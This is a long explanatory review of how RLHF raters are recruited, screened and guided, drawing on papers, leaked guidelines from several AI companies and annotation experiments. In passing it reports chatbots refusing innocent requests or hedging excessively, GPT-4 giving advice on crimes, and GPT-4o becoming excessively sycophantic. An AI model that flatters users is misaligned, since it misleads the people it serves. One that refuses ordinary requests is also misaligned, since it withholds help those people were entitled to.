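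- **Ranking responses.** Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
- **Writing responses.** Candidates answered sensitive prompts that called for some nuance, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7.
- **Knowledge of different groups.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so they used this question to assemble a varied team.

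OpenAI's researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average writing score of 6, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. Two of the four criteria directly rewarded agreement with OpenAI's staff. A candidate who found political jokes less upsetting than the researchers did would have scored lower on flagging, even after reading every item carefully.

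After selecting raters, Ouyang and colleagues onboarded them, gave them detailed instructions for each task and set up a chat room where researchers answered questions. They kept the team small to make close communication easier. To save money, they collected only one label for most comparisons. They wrote that the resulting preferences depended on the instructions, on rating being a paid job and on who was paying. They also called for more study of how different instructions affect raters' choices and the model's behaviour.

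The project also included held-out raters, who produced no training data. They came from the same vendors but, according to Ouyang and colleagues, took no screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters who produced the training data, a gap too large to be sampling error.

So the screening wasn't necessary for high agreement, and the 72.6% isn't evidence that it worked. The figures don't show that screening made raters agree less, either, because the two groups may have judged items of different difficulty, which mattered a great deal in the summarization project. The figures also measure agreement between raters, while the test selected for agreement with researchers. Screened raters might have agreed more with the researchers and still disagreed more with each other.

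Held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, about as often as the training raters did. This is good evidence that InstructGPT hadn't simply learned the particular tastes of its 40 training raters. But GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, and almost anyone would prefer a model that did. The test prompts also gave little opportunity to reveal differences in raters' values, because only 0.8% asked for a moral judgment and 3.9% asked for advice. The held-out raters presumably worked from OpenAI's instructions too. If so, the comparison can't show how those instructions affected the model.

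Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar test on their reward models. They divided their raters into five groups, trained on four groups at a time and tried to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for raters whose labels were used in training. The small drop suggests that the raters had similar preferences. All five groups probably came from the screened team, so the similarity could come from ordinary human preferences or from the selection and training they had all been through.

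### Anthropic leaves more to the raters

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser approach at Anthropic. Raters held open-ended conversations with a model and saw two responses at each turn. In one version of the task, they chose the more helpful and honest response. In another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

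The researchers selected raters by reading samples of their conversations with the model, rather than by measuring how often their choices matched a gold answer. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges of the model's responses. At first they reviewed only the most prolific raters, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. They eventually had around 30 preferred raters, about half from Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

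With these methods, raters agreed with researchers on only 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons. After correcting for guessing between two options, agreement was 0.26, about the same as OpenAI's 2019 figure for sentiment. Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was poor, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

Even so, the largest reward model trained on these raters' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. One would expect this if much of the disagreement was random. The raters' shared preferences were apparently a little closer to the researchers' view than a typical single judgment was. The low agreement between researchers and individual raters (63%) may therefore have done less damage than it would seem.

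Researchers messaged the preferred group of raters on Slack every day and discussed difficult cases there. They also linked to longer instructions with worked examples, which included praise for suitably humble answers and a warning never to reward invented facts. Such guidance can shift a whole group's judgments in one direction, even if nobody takes a test. But it didn't always work. Raters often preferred responses that contained web links, even when the links didn't lead anywhere.

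Bai and colleagues did without the usual checks. They explain that gold items are hard to use when every rater is having a different conversation with a model that changes from week to week. They did ask raters to review each other's choices, but raters who brought up difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores because the responses were harder to tell apart. Removing raters with low scores could have excluded those who were testing the model most seriously.

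### Tighter control and specialist raters

*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training safer models, supervised its raters much more closely. The team used 70 full-time crowd raters supplied by a data company and discussed problems with that company almost every day for two months. It accepted work only if agreement reached 90% in the batches it inspected. Over those two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

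Raters learning the rules doesn't explain all of the rise in agreement, because the rules changed too. The researchers decided that their original criteria for calling an exchange harmful were too simple, and they credit the revised criteria with an increase in agreement of about 15%. Practice, feedback or pressure to meet the target could explain the rest. The labels were also partly judgments of whether something was harmful, where chance agreement can be high, so the percentages are hard to compare with those for OpenAI's paired summaries.

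*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces how such controls have since developed across Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. For the first HelpSteer, in 2023, raters had to pass a training course and preliminary assignments before they could join, and Nvidia added manual reviews to its automated checks. HelpSteer2 added the filtering described in the previous section.

HelpSteer3 is much larger, with over 40,000 pairs and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Nvidia divided the work by subject and set stricter requirements for the specialist parts. Raters of science and mathematics responses needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience as software engineers, and raters of responses in other languages had to be fluent in them. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though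 they could use the strongest AI models as judges.

Three to five people rated each pair on a six-point scale and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet to check facts but couldn't use language models. The guidelines varied by subject. Raters of code, for instance, considered whether a program had enough comments and followed established coding styles, so their preferences reflected professional convention as well as correctness.

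Nvidia reports a kappa of 0.890 for the finished dataset, measured in the same way as for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. Filtering probably accounts for a large part of the score. As with HelpSteer2, they kept only the judgments of each pair that were closest to one another and dropped the most disputed pairs. Those steps had sharply raised the earlier dataset's kappa without any change in the raters. The 0.890 figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the specialists agreed when they first judged the pairs.

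Wang and colleagues also noticed that the strength of raters' preferences differed between vendors. Scale AI managed the raters for general questions, science and code, who most often called one response clearly better. Translated, a translation company, managed the raters for other languages, who most often chose ratings near the middle of the rating scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might train its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments.

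They also suggest another explanation, that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses to them more alike. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations with ChatGPT. But Nvidia also took its coding prompts from ShareGPT, and the code ratings show the stronger pattern. This somewhat supports the vendor explanation, but it may simply be easier to see that one program is better than another.

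If vendors have such habits, they could affect training even when raters agree about which response is better. Nvidia excluded pairs with an average rating of zero from its reward model's training data. Raters who hedge will produce more of these pairs, so a vendor that encourages hedging would supply fewer usable ones. In HelpSteer3, that could unintentionally reduce the influence of speakers of other languages.

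### Asking people for their own opinion

Nvidia's filtering makes sense if one response in each pair is better and raters sometimes fail to notice. For Community Alignment, a preference dataset from 2025, by contrast, 3,603 people in five countries were told to give their own opinion. This is what the previous section called descriptive rating, and it changes the purpose of selecting and checking raters.

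A developer can still check that raters chosen to represent a wider group read both responses, but screening like OpenAI's or filtering like Nvidia's would make the sample less representative. The important facts about these raters are where they come from, how the developer recruited them and whom they can reasonably represent.

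## What do rater guidelines tell raters to prefer?

Rater guidelines usually define a good response, rank qualities that can conflict and include worked examples. Many also cover tone, refusals and what to do with a task that a rater shouldn't judge. Developers rarely publish their guidelines in full, so outsiders rely heavily on appendices to research papers and on leaks.

### Helpful, truthful and harmless

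The appendix to the InstructGPT paper contains one of the more detailed published sets of rater guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined each word. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't ramble. A truthful one doesn't invent details or mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should correct the false premise, not reply that the reason is unclear. A harmless response doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property or the environment.

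Definitions don't settle conflicts, so OpenAI added an order of priority. In its final instructions, a more truthful and harmless response should usually beat a more helpful one. The more helpful response wins only if it meets three conditions:

- it is much more helpful than the other;
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task doesn't seem to be in a high-stakes area, such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice.

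In borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

But OpenAI used this order only to evaluate the finished models. When collecting training data, it told raters to put helpfulness above both truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that any other order would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later work. Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter, and one response writes it while the other declines. The response with the letter should win under the training instructions but lose under the evaluation instructions. Someone who read only the evaluation instructions would therefore misunderstand what raters had taught InstructGPT.

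Other developers handled the conflict differently. The Polish PLLuM project used safety mainly as a tie-breaker. Anthropic's 2022 project collected judgments of helpfulness and harm separately, so raters did not have to choose between them. Anthropic's researchers then set the balance when they combined the two kinds of data.

### Tone, refusals and rejected tasks

Under *Project Omni*, a set of instructions for rating chatbots that play characters, failing on certain qualities outweighs a response's other strengths. The document is undated and doesn't name a developer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) summarizes a Business Insider report that Meta was working with the labelling company Alignerr on a project of the same name, which aimed to bring users back to Meta's chatbots. The instructions probably come from that project,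 but the shared name doesn't prove it.

Raters score each response from 1 to 3 on grammar, presentation, language consistency, fluency and overall understandability. They also mark whether it uses the wrong language, refuses a safe request, sounds preachy or reads like a template. A response with the lowest score for grammar, presentation, language consistency or fluency can't win, however useful its content. None of these labels covers accuracy, although Meta or its contractors may have checked that elsewhere. In one worked example, a wrong description of paella does count against a response, but under language consistency.

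For the overall choice, raters mark one response as "much better" if they would enjoy continuing the conversation with it and the other has major problems. If Meta did want people to come back, including enjoyment in the criteria is a fairly direct way to put that business aim into preference data.

The instructions define a preachy response as moralistic, judgmental or lecturing. In the worked example, an active person is thinking of getting a dog, and both responses recommend the same four breeds. The response labeled "preachy" opens by asking the user to be absolutely sure about the choice of pet, while the preferred, "neutral" one opens by calling dog ownership a wonderful experience. The first response hardly moralizes, and the second isn't neutral, because it endorses the plan. A rater who learned from this example might penalize any doubt about a user's plans and reward enthusiasm,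 although the definition requires neither.

Another example illustrates its rule poorly because it uses a stilted sentence about the "paradigmatic shift towards explainable AI" as a model of clear, natural English. Raters who took that sentence as their standard might reward similar prose, which most readers would rather not get from a chatbot.

Raters could also reject a task if both responses contained sensitive content, meaning anything that might cause offence, particularly about religion, race, gender, politics, sexuality or disability. If only one response contained such content, raters were to choose the other, unless that one was bad. Rejected tasks leave gaps in the preference data, so a reward model can't learn from them which of two sensitive answers is better. The second rule favours responses that avoid sensitive subjects. The "false refusal" label works against this by penalizing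 responses that fail to answer safe requests, but raters still have to decide which requests are safe.

### Project Lily

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) described instruction guides, staff chats and a rating system that OpenAI used for hundreds of contractors. For each real ChatGPT conversation, a contractor read the user's prompt, summarized what the user seemed to want, and then rated and critiqued a set of responses.

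A rater's summary of the user's request can influence the rating that follows. Suppose a user writes that they can't sleep before an exam. A rater who records this as a request for sympathy will probably favour a different response from one who records it as a request for advice.

One guide describes an excellent response as helpful, accurate, and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Cox also saw documents showing that OpenAI had contractors make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users or agree too readily) and discourage it from presenting itself as human. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Patel, 2026), which draws on the same reporting, gives examples: ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like". Raters also look for condescension, emojis and too much "AI-speak".

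OpenAI wants both warmth and less flattery, and these goals can conflict. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, report that making five language models warmer also made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. Raters might prevent some of this by rewarding warmth while penalizing flattery, but the experiment didn't test that. The word "appropriately" leaves each rater to decide when kindness becomes flattery.

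Accuracy may count for less in practice than the guide implies. Patel reports that raters on Project Lily don't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. If so, a pleasant response with a subtle error could beat a correct but awkward one, unless OpenAI catches the error in another project.

Raters must escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise possible safety concerns. This protects users and may bring in someone better qualified. But if the escalated tasks are never returned to the ordinary ratings, those ratings will include few of the cases where warmth and caution conflict most.

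### xAI's principles and Meta's limits

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, gave its raters more openly political instructions. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, published in February 2025, draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. New raters, whom xAI calls tutors, had to review a training document with ten principles. These included being unbiased, not following popular narratives uncritically, and not moralizing, preaching or judging.

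Raters need some idea of what counts as bias to apply "be unbiased", and xAI gave them one through worked examples. It labelled each example either a model of what Grok should be or a violation of its principles. Grok should answer "a hard yes" when asked whether racism can affect white people. A response that described the effects of racism on marginalized groups was labelled a violation. Another was a violation partly because Grok denied having opinions and then described possible benefits of a diversity quota at Disney.

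The second example could teach raters to notice when a response contradicts itself, which is useful whatever their politics, but it could also teach them to distrust favourable comments about diversity quotas. xAI also told raters that Grok shouldn't claim both sides have merit when they don't, so someone had to decide which disputes had two reasonable sides.

Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to heavily favour right-wing beliefs, and one thought the process was meant to filter out left-leaning raters. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, considered the work very normal. These are the impressions of a few people in a company of about 1,000. The worked examples are better evidence because they show which answers xAI wanted.

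According to a Reuters investigation carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta's internal "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages and defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, told Tech Policy Press that Meta had written it partly for the contractors who train its models.

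Meta's chatbot standards described acceptable behaviour, which wasn't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". They could help a rater reject a response, but not decide which of two permitted responses to prefer. The standards allowed a chatbot to produce a knowingly false article if the chatbot stated that the article was untrue, and to show adults being punched but not killed. They prohibited definitive medical, legal or financial advice in words such as "I recommend".

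The standards also allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic but said those passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and it removed them after Reuters asked about them. But according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. A company's stated policy can therefore differ from what it has told its contractors.

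### Quality, taste and values

Some of these instructions are quality rules that almost any user would accept, such as that a summary shouldn't contain invented details. The Google manuals described in TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* are largely of this kind, since they dealt with problems such as the Bard chatbot's difficulty with complex questions.

Other instructions reflect a company's product preferences. OpenAI's limit on emojis will please some users and annoy others, but neither group has much reason to call it unjust. xAI's rule on how to discuss racism, by contrast, is a contested value choice, because people disagree about the right answer for moral and political reasons.

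A single instruction can mix quality with taste or values. Project Lily's description of an excellent response puts accuracy, a matter of quality, in the same sentence as warmth, which is mostly a matter of taste. How warm a chatbot should be with a lonely or distressed user is also a value choice. The ban on chatbots saying "I know what that's like" improves accuracy, because the statement is false when a chatbot makes it. The ban also reflects a view about how attached people should become to chatbots, and someone who found the phrase comforting might disagree.

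Guidelines could change which of two responses raters prefer. In a hypothetical case, a user is excited about investing their savings in a friend's restaurant and asks how to do it. Response A congratulates them and gives full instructions. Response B first asks whether they could afford to lose the money, then gives shorter instructions.

| Guidelines | Probable winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | A | It gives more of the help that the user requested |
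| InstructGPT, evaluation | B | The user's savings are at risk, so avoiding harm comes first |
| *Project Omni* | A | B resembles the worked example of a preachy response |
| Project Lily | Unclear | A is warmer, but its congratulations might count as flattery |

Careful raters could produce any of these results without making a mistake.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document describing how its models should behave. When OpenAI released the first draft in May 2024, it wrote that it intended to use the document as "guidelines for researchers and data labelers" who create data for RLHF. OpenAI hadn't yet used the Model Spec in that form, but had drawn parts of it from existing RLHF documentation. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a news article from that month, also described it as high-level guidelines for human labelers.

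Later versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* address the model more directly. *SpecEval* records updates in February and April 2025, and the version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) consists mostly of "direct instructions to the model". OpenAI wrote that it was training its models to align with these principles, and that the public version might leave out some details but was fully consistent with the behaviour it intended. OpenAI could therefore give raters further rules that didn't contradict the Model Spec but that readers couldn't work out from the published text.

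The InstructGPT instructions ranked qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, but the Model Spec mainly ranks instructions by their authority. Root rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI's system messages, from developers who build on its models, and from users. Defaults that a user can override just by implication come last. A rater can use this ranking to see that a response wrongly obeyed a user over a developer. The ranking is less helpful for choosing between two responses that both obey the right instruction, when one is kinder and the other more candid.

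A published rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour either. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the rules in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that an April 2025 update nevertheless made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic. Because the rule was public, outsiders could see that OpenAI had failed to meet its own standard. Interconnects had welcomed the first draft in *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* because it would help people tell intended behaviour from side effects of training.

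### When guidelines are too vague

OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that unwanted behaviour can arise when "instructions to labelers were underspecified". For example, the model might give advice on committing crimes, or become too cautious and refuse innocent requests or hedge excessively.

One vague guideline could plausibly cause both problems. Suppose OpenAI doesn't explain how to treat questions about lock-picking, and half the raters reward a refusal while half reward an answer. The even split pushes the model neither way, so its behaviour depends on what it learned elsewhere. It may refuse a locked-out homeowner if it treats the question like a request for help with burglary, or help a burglar if it treats the question like any other practical one. Even detailed principles leave raters some discretion, which researchers have measured in preference data.

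OpenAI's explanation that vague instructions caused the original problem comes from people who knew the instructions and the model well. But the GPT-4 report doesn't describe an experiment in which OpenAI changed only the instructions and retrained the model. OpenAI did report safer behaviour after its safety training, which added an automated check that scored responses against written rules. Since that check was a new source of reward, the improvement can't confirm that vague instructions were the cause.

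### What a leaked document cannot show

A leaked guideline is good evidence of what a developer wanted at some point, but it seldom shows how long the instruction applied. According to Patel, one Project Lily rater complained that the rules constantly changed and often clashed. xAI's employees could confirm only that their training document was still in use in early 2025. TechRepublic reported that anyone with the link could edit some of the files from Scale AI, so a copy that surfaces later may not match the version raters used.

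A leaked guideline also doesn't show whether raters followed it. Raters for Google's Bard told Fortune (2023) that an automated system flagged them for working too slowly, which Google disputed. Raters under that pressure might skip the slower checks in a long manual. Other raters may not have made the judgments themselves, since OpenAI reportedly dismissed several contractors for using AI tools (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI*, 2026).

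Even careful ratings may never be used to train a model. In a Guardian article reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025), Google said that its quality raters' judgments helped it measure its systems but did "not directly impact our algorithms or models". The word "directly" leaves room for indirect influence, because a company that measures two versions of a model can release the one its raters prefer. The guidelines could then affect which model the public gets, even if Google never trained a reward model on the ratings.

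## What do experiments show when instructions or training are changed?

Researchers give similar groups of people the same items with different instructions or training, then compare the labels. This lets them study what raters would have chosen without a particular guideline, which they can't learn from reading a leaked one. Some researchers also train a model on each group's labels and check whether the difference carries over to the models.

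### Detailed rules against a short definition

Röttger and colleagues, who drew the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive rating, randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition. The kappa in the table is a version for more than two raters.

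| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

If dissent were spread evenly over the posts, 73.9% agreement would mean that about three of the 20 raters dissented on each post, and 93.7% would mean that fewer than one did. Asking about "criteria" and supplying a short definition did not raise agreement, so the detail in the guidelines made the difference. Raters with the short definition disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their own opinion, so they probably relied on their own opinions too.

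This evidence covers only labels, and high agreement doesn't show which way the verdicts moved. The agreement rates and kappas imply that the rarer label made up about 20% of judgments in the opinion group and about 17% in the guideline group. If that label was "hateful" in both groups, the guidelines hardly changed how often raters called posts hateful, and mainly led them to agree more on which posts were. That could have reversed the majority verdict on many posts or on very few.

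### Asking about facts or about the rule

Raters can also reach different verdicts under the same rule, depending on which question they answer. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online forum comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

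The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each rule. For every item, 20 crowd raters who hadn't seen the rule said whether each of the three features was present. If a rater said yes to any of them, the researchers counted a violation. Another 20 ratings per item came from people who read the rule, judged whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons.

The two methods should give the same result, but the factual questions produced more violations under all four rules. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of the meal items.

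Part of this gap could come from errors adding up across features. Someone who wrongly says yes to an absent feature 5% of the time will report at least one of three absent features 14% of the time. But people who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so accumulated errors probably aren't the whole explanation. Missing context isn't the whole explanation either, because the gap remained when another group answered the factual questions after learning their purpose, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone.

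The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were harsher than people who directly judged whether the rule was broken. They were also less accurate at predicting those people's verdicts, and the loss in accuracy was about the same as from randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. For forum comments, using labels from the right question improved accuracy by 5.54%, compared with 2.12% from using a larger model.

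So the effect carried over to trained models, though these models only sort items and don't write responses. If it also holds for chatbots, it is a problem for developers who have raters judge separate qualities and then combine the answers with a formula. For example, a developer might ask raters whether a response contains medical advice and whether it lacks a warning, then apply the company's rule automatically. The resulting model could be stricter than one trained on raters' direct judgments of whether the response broke the rule.

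Balagopalan and colleagues would count even the judgments of Röttger's guideline group as factual, because its members decided whether a post met a definition, not whether it violated a content policy. Raters who thought they were deciding whether to remove the post might have been more lenient.

### The same definitions on different screens

The layout of the rating screen can change labels too. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same tutorial, with the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, so the experiment tested the interface rather than the guidelines. Each of 3,000 tweets received three labels under each layout.

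| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

People applied both labels least often when they saw them on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. They cite survey research showing that people take shortcuts to save effort, which may explain the low figures. For example, a rater who has already ticked "offensive" might not consider "hate speech" as well.

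They then trained a separate copy of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout. The models made different predictions. On a test set that combined all five layouts, balanced accuracy for hate speech (the average of accuracy on hateful and on other tweets) ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and for offensive language from 77.2% to 80.2%.

Models whose training and test labels came from the same layout did no better than the others. They should have done better if each model had learned a standard specific to its layout. Across layouts, the models' predictions about hate speech also agreed more (0.75 to 0.84 on a chance-corrected scale like kappa) than the raters' majority labels did (0.48 to 0.60).

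Much of the disagreement between the human labels may therefore have been noise that averaged out in training. Each majority label came from only three people, and no second group of raters used the same layout, so we don't know how much two groups would differ anyway. The experiment is good evidence that layout changes how often raters apply a label, but weaker evidence that a model trained on those labels learns a different standard.

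### Copying the examples

People can copy features of a worked example that its author never meant to recommend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of test questions for language models that crowd workers wrote after reading instructions with examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one wording pattern, such as opening with "How long", and about 60% of the questions workers wrote had the same pattern.

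Some tasks call for a certain kind of question, so the overlap alone doesn't prove copying. The researchers therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples in the instructions. Of the questions about how long events last, 68% used "how long" when the instructions had examples, compared with 38% when they didn't. Of the questions about who or what a passage refers to, 32% asked for a name in the typical wording with examples, compared with 8% without. These differences are large, although the group was small.

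Parmar and colleagues also trained models to answer such questions. When trained only on questions with the common pattern, the smaller of two models scored an average of 55.9 on new questions with that pattern and 42.2 on questions without it. When trained on all the questions, it scored 56.4 and 52.4, and the larger model's gap was smaller still. In some datasets, the questions without the pattern may have been harder. But in one dataset about numbers in a text, the score on those questions rose from 31.8 to 78.9 when the model trained on both kinds, so the narrow training data had caused the low score there.

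These people were writing questions, not comparing responses. A writer has to think of something and may imitate the example, whereas a rater only has to choose between two texts. The result is most relevant when raters write responses themselves, as they sometimes did for PLLuM. It still makes it more plausible that a rater who studies one "preachy" response about buying a dog will penalize similar wording elsewhere, but Parmar and colleagues didn't test that.

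### Teaching people a standard of judgment

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) traced how training people affected their choices, the reward learned from those choices, and the resulting behaviour, though only in a simple game. A vehicle moves across a grid, losing one point for every move, gaining one for each coin, and gaining 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the game. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths from the same starting point.

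People can judge such paths by at least two standards. **Partial return** is the number of points the vehicle collects along the path. **Regret** is the number of points it gives up by not making the best possible choices.

Suppose the goal is five moves away. Path A makes three moves away from it and picks up two coins, for a partial return of −1. Path B makes three moves towards the goal and picks up nothing, for a partial return of −3. Partial return therefore favours A.

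Path B is better when measured by regret. From the start, the vehicle can get a total of at most 45, by driving straight to the goal. Path B can still end with 45, so its regret is 0. Path A leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal, and if there are no more coins, it can end with at most 41, so its regret is 4. Given these differences, the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 88% of people would choose A under partial return and 98% would choose B under regret.

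An algorithm that learns the value of coins from such choices has to assume that people choose by one standard. If people choose B because it is the wiser route, but the algorithm assumes they compare partial returns, it will infer that coins lose points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by changing how people choose, without changing the algorithm's assumption.

In their main training experiment, ten people learned to calculate partial return and ten learned to calculate regret. Both groups studied a worked example, practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs of paths. A control group of ten learned only the game. Both trained groups followed their assigned standard significantly more closely than the control group. The researchers also changed the on-screen question to suit each standard, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

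The team then used each group's choices to learn a reward for the game and worked out how the vehicle would behave if it maximized that reward. Training people in regret led to near-best play more often than no training did. Training them in partial return led to worse play even though their choices fitted the algorithm's assumption better, so labels that consistently follow the intended rule don't guarantee a better model. The researchers attribute the worse play to a mathematical difficulty in recovering the true reward from partial returns.

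They also tried other ways of influencing people:

| What changed | Target standard | Did choices move towards it? | Did the vehicle play better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen displayed each path's value | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, judging in another | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
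| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reworded question only | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The screen display worked even though nobody told participants to use the numbers. It isn't practical for collecting real preference data, because a developer who already knew the correct values wouldn't need people's preferences.

In the new game, participants judged a spaceship's path under different scoring rules. People trained in partial return carried the standard over, but people trained in regret didn't. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating and following the standard, so the researchers suspect they were tired. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well. The spaceship still played better after regret training, even though the choices hadn't moved towards regret. The researchers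 judged these improvements from performance curves, without a statistical test, so some may be noise.

To test wording alone, the team replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect, and the effect was small. In a version of the game with an element of chance, where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved people towards the standard it was meant to encourage, and one significantly moved them towards a different standard.

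The display experiment had about 40 people per group, and the other experiments had nine or ten. The statistical tests compared individual choices, so a few unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results.

Single-turn chat data may behave differently, because when a rater compares two responses to one prompt, each response counts as a single step. Regret is then the best available reward minus the response's own reward. The best available reward is the same for both responses, so the one with the higher reward always has the lower regret, and training raters to use one standard instead of the other would not change which response they prefer. The two standards can favor different choices when raters judge a long conversation or an AI agent's work over many steps, where a rater could credit an agent for a good result so far or for sound decisions.

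The game also had a known goal, and every participant learned the same scoring rules, so the training changed only how they turned those rules into choices. Chatbot raters have no such scoring rules, and their guidelines cover both how to judge and what to value. An experiment on chat data would have to separate the effects of these two kinds of guidance to show whether training had clarified raters' preferences or replaced them.

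### Knowing that an AI will learn from the choice

People sometimes change their choices just because they know they are training an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI to make proposals.

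*Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (WashU, 2024), an article from the researchers' university, describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6. People who believed they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when this cost them money and whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. They continued to do so when they played again after learning that their answers would no longer train an AI.

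People may have been deliberately teaching the AI to be fair, but the researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives. Kool told WashU that the setting may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Three follow-up experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) support his caution. Some participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals, including their own in some cases. Someone thinking ahead about money would accept low offers so that the AI would learn to accept them too. Participants rejected unfair offers instead, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of intuition more than calculation.

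The evidence concerns people's choices in a game about money, which is very different from comparing two chatbot responses. But it complicates the idea of collecting raters' natural preferences, because paid raters usually know that an AI will learn from their work. Even without guidelines, they may record how they want an AI to behave rather than which response they would enjoy most. Whether that counts as an error depends on the role the developer wants raters to play. Because the effect lasted, raters may also carry habits from one project to the next.

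### Guidance and tools for rating AI responses

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same raters label three similar sets of language-model response pairs under different conditions, then trained reward models on the results. For one set, raters saw only the conversation and the two responses. For another, they also saw AI-written notes on each pair, which gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities the user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair.

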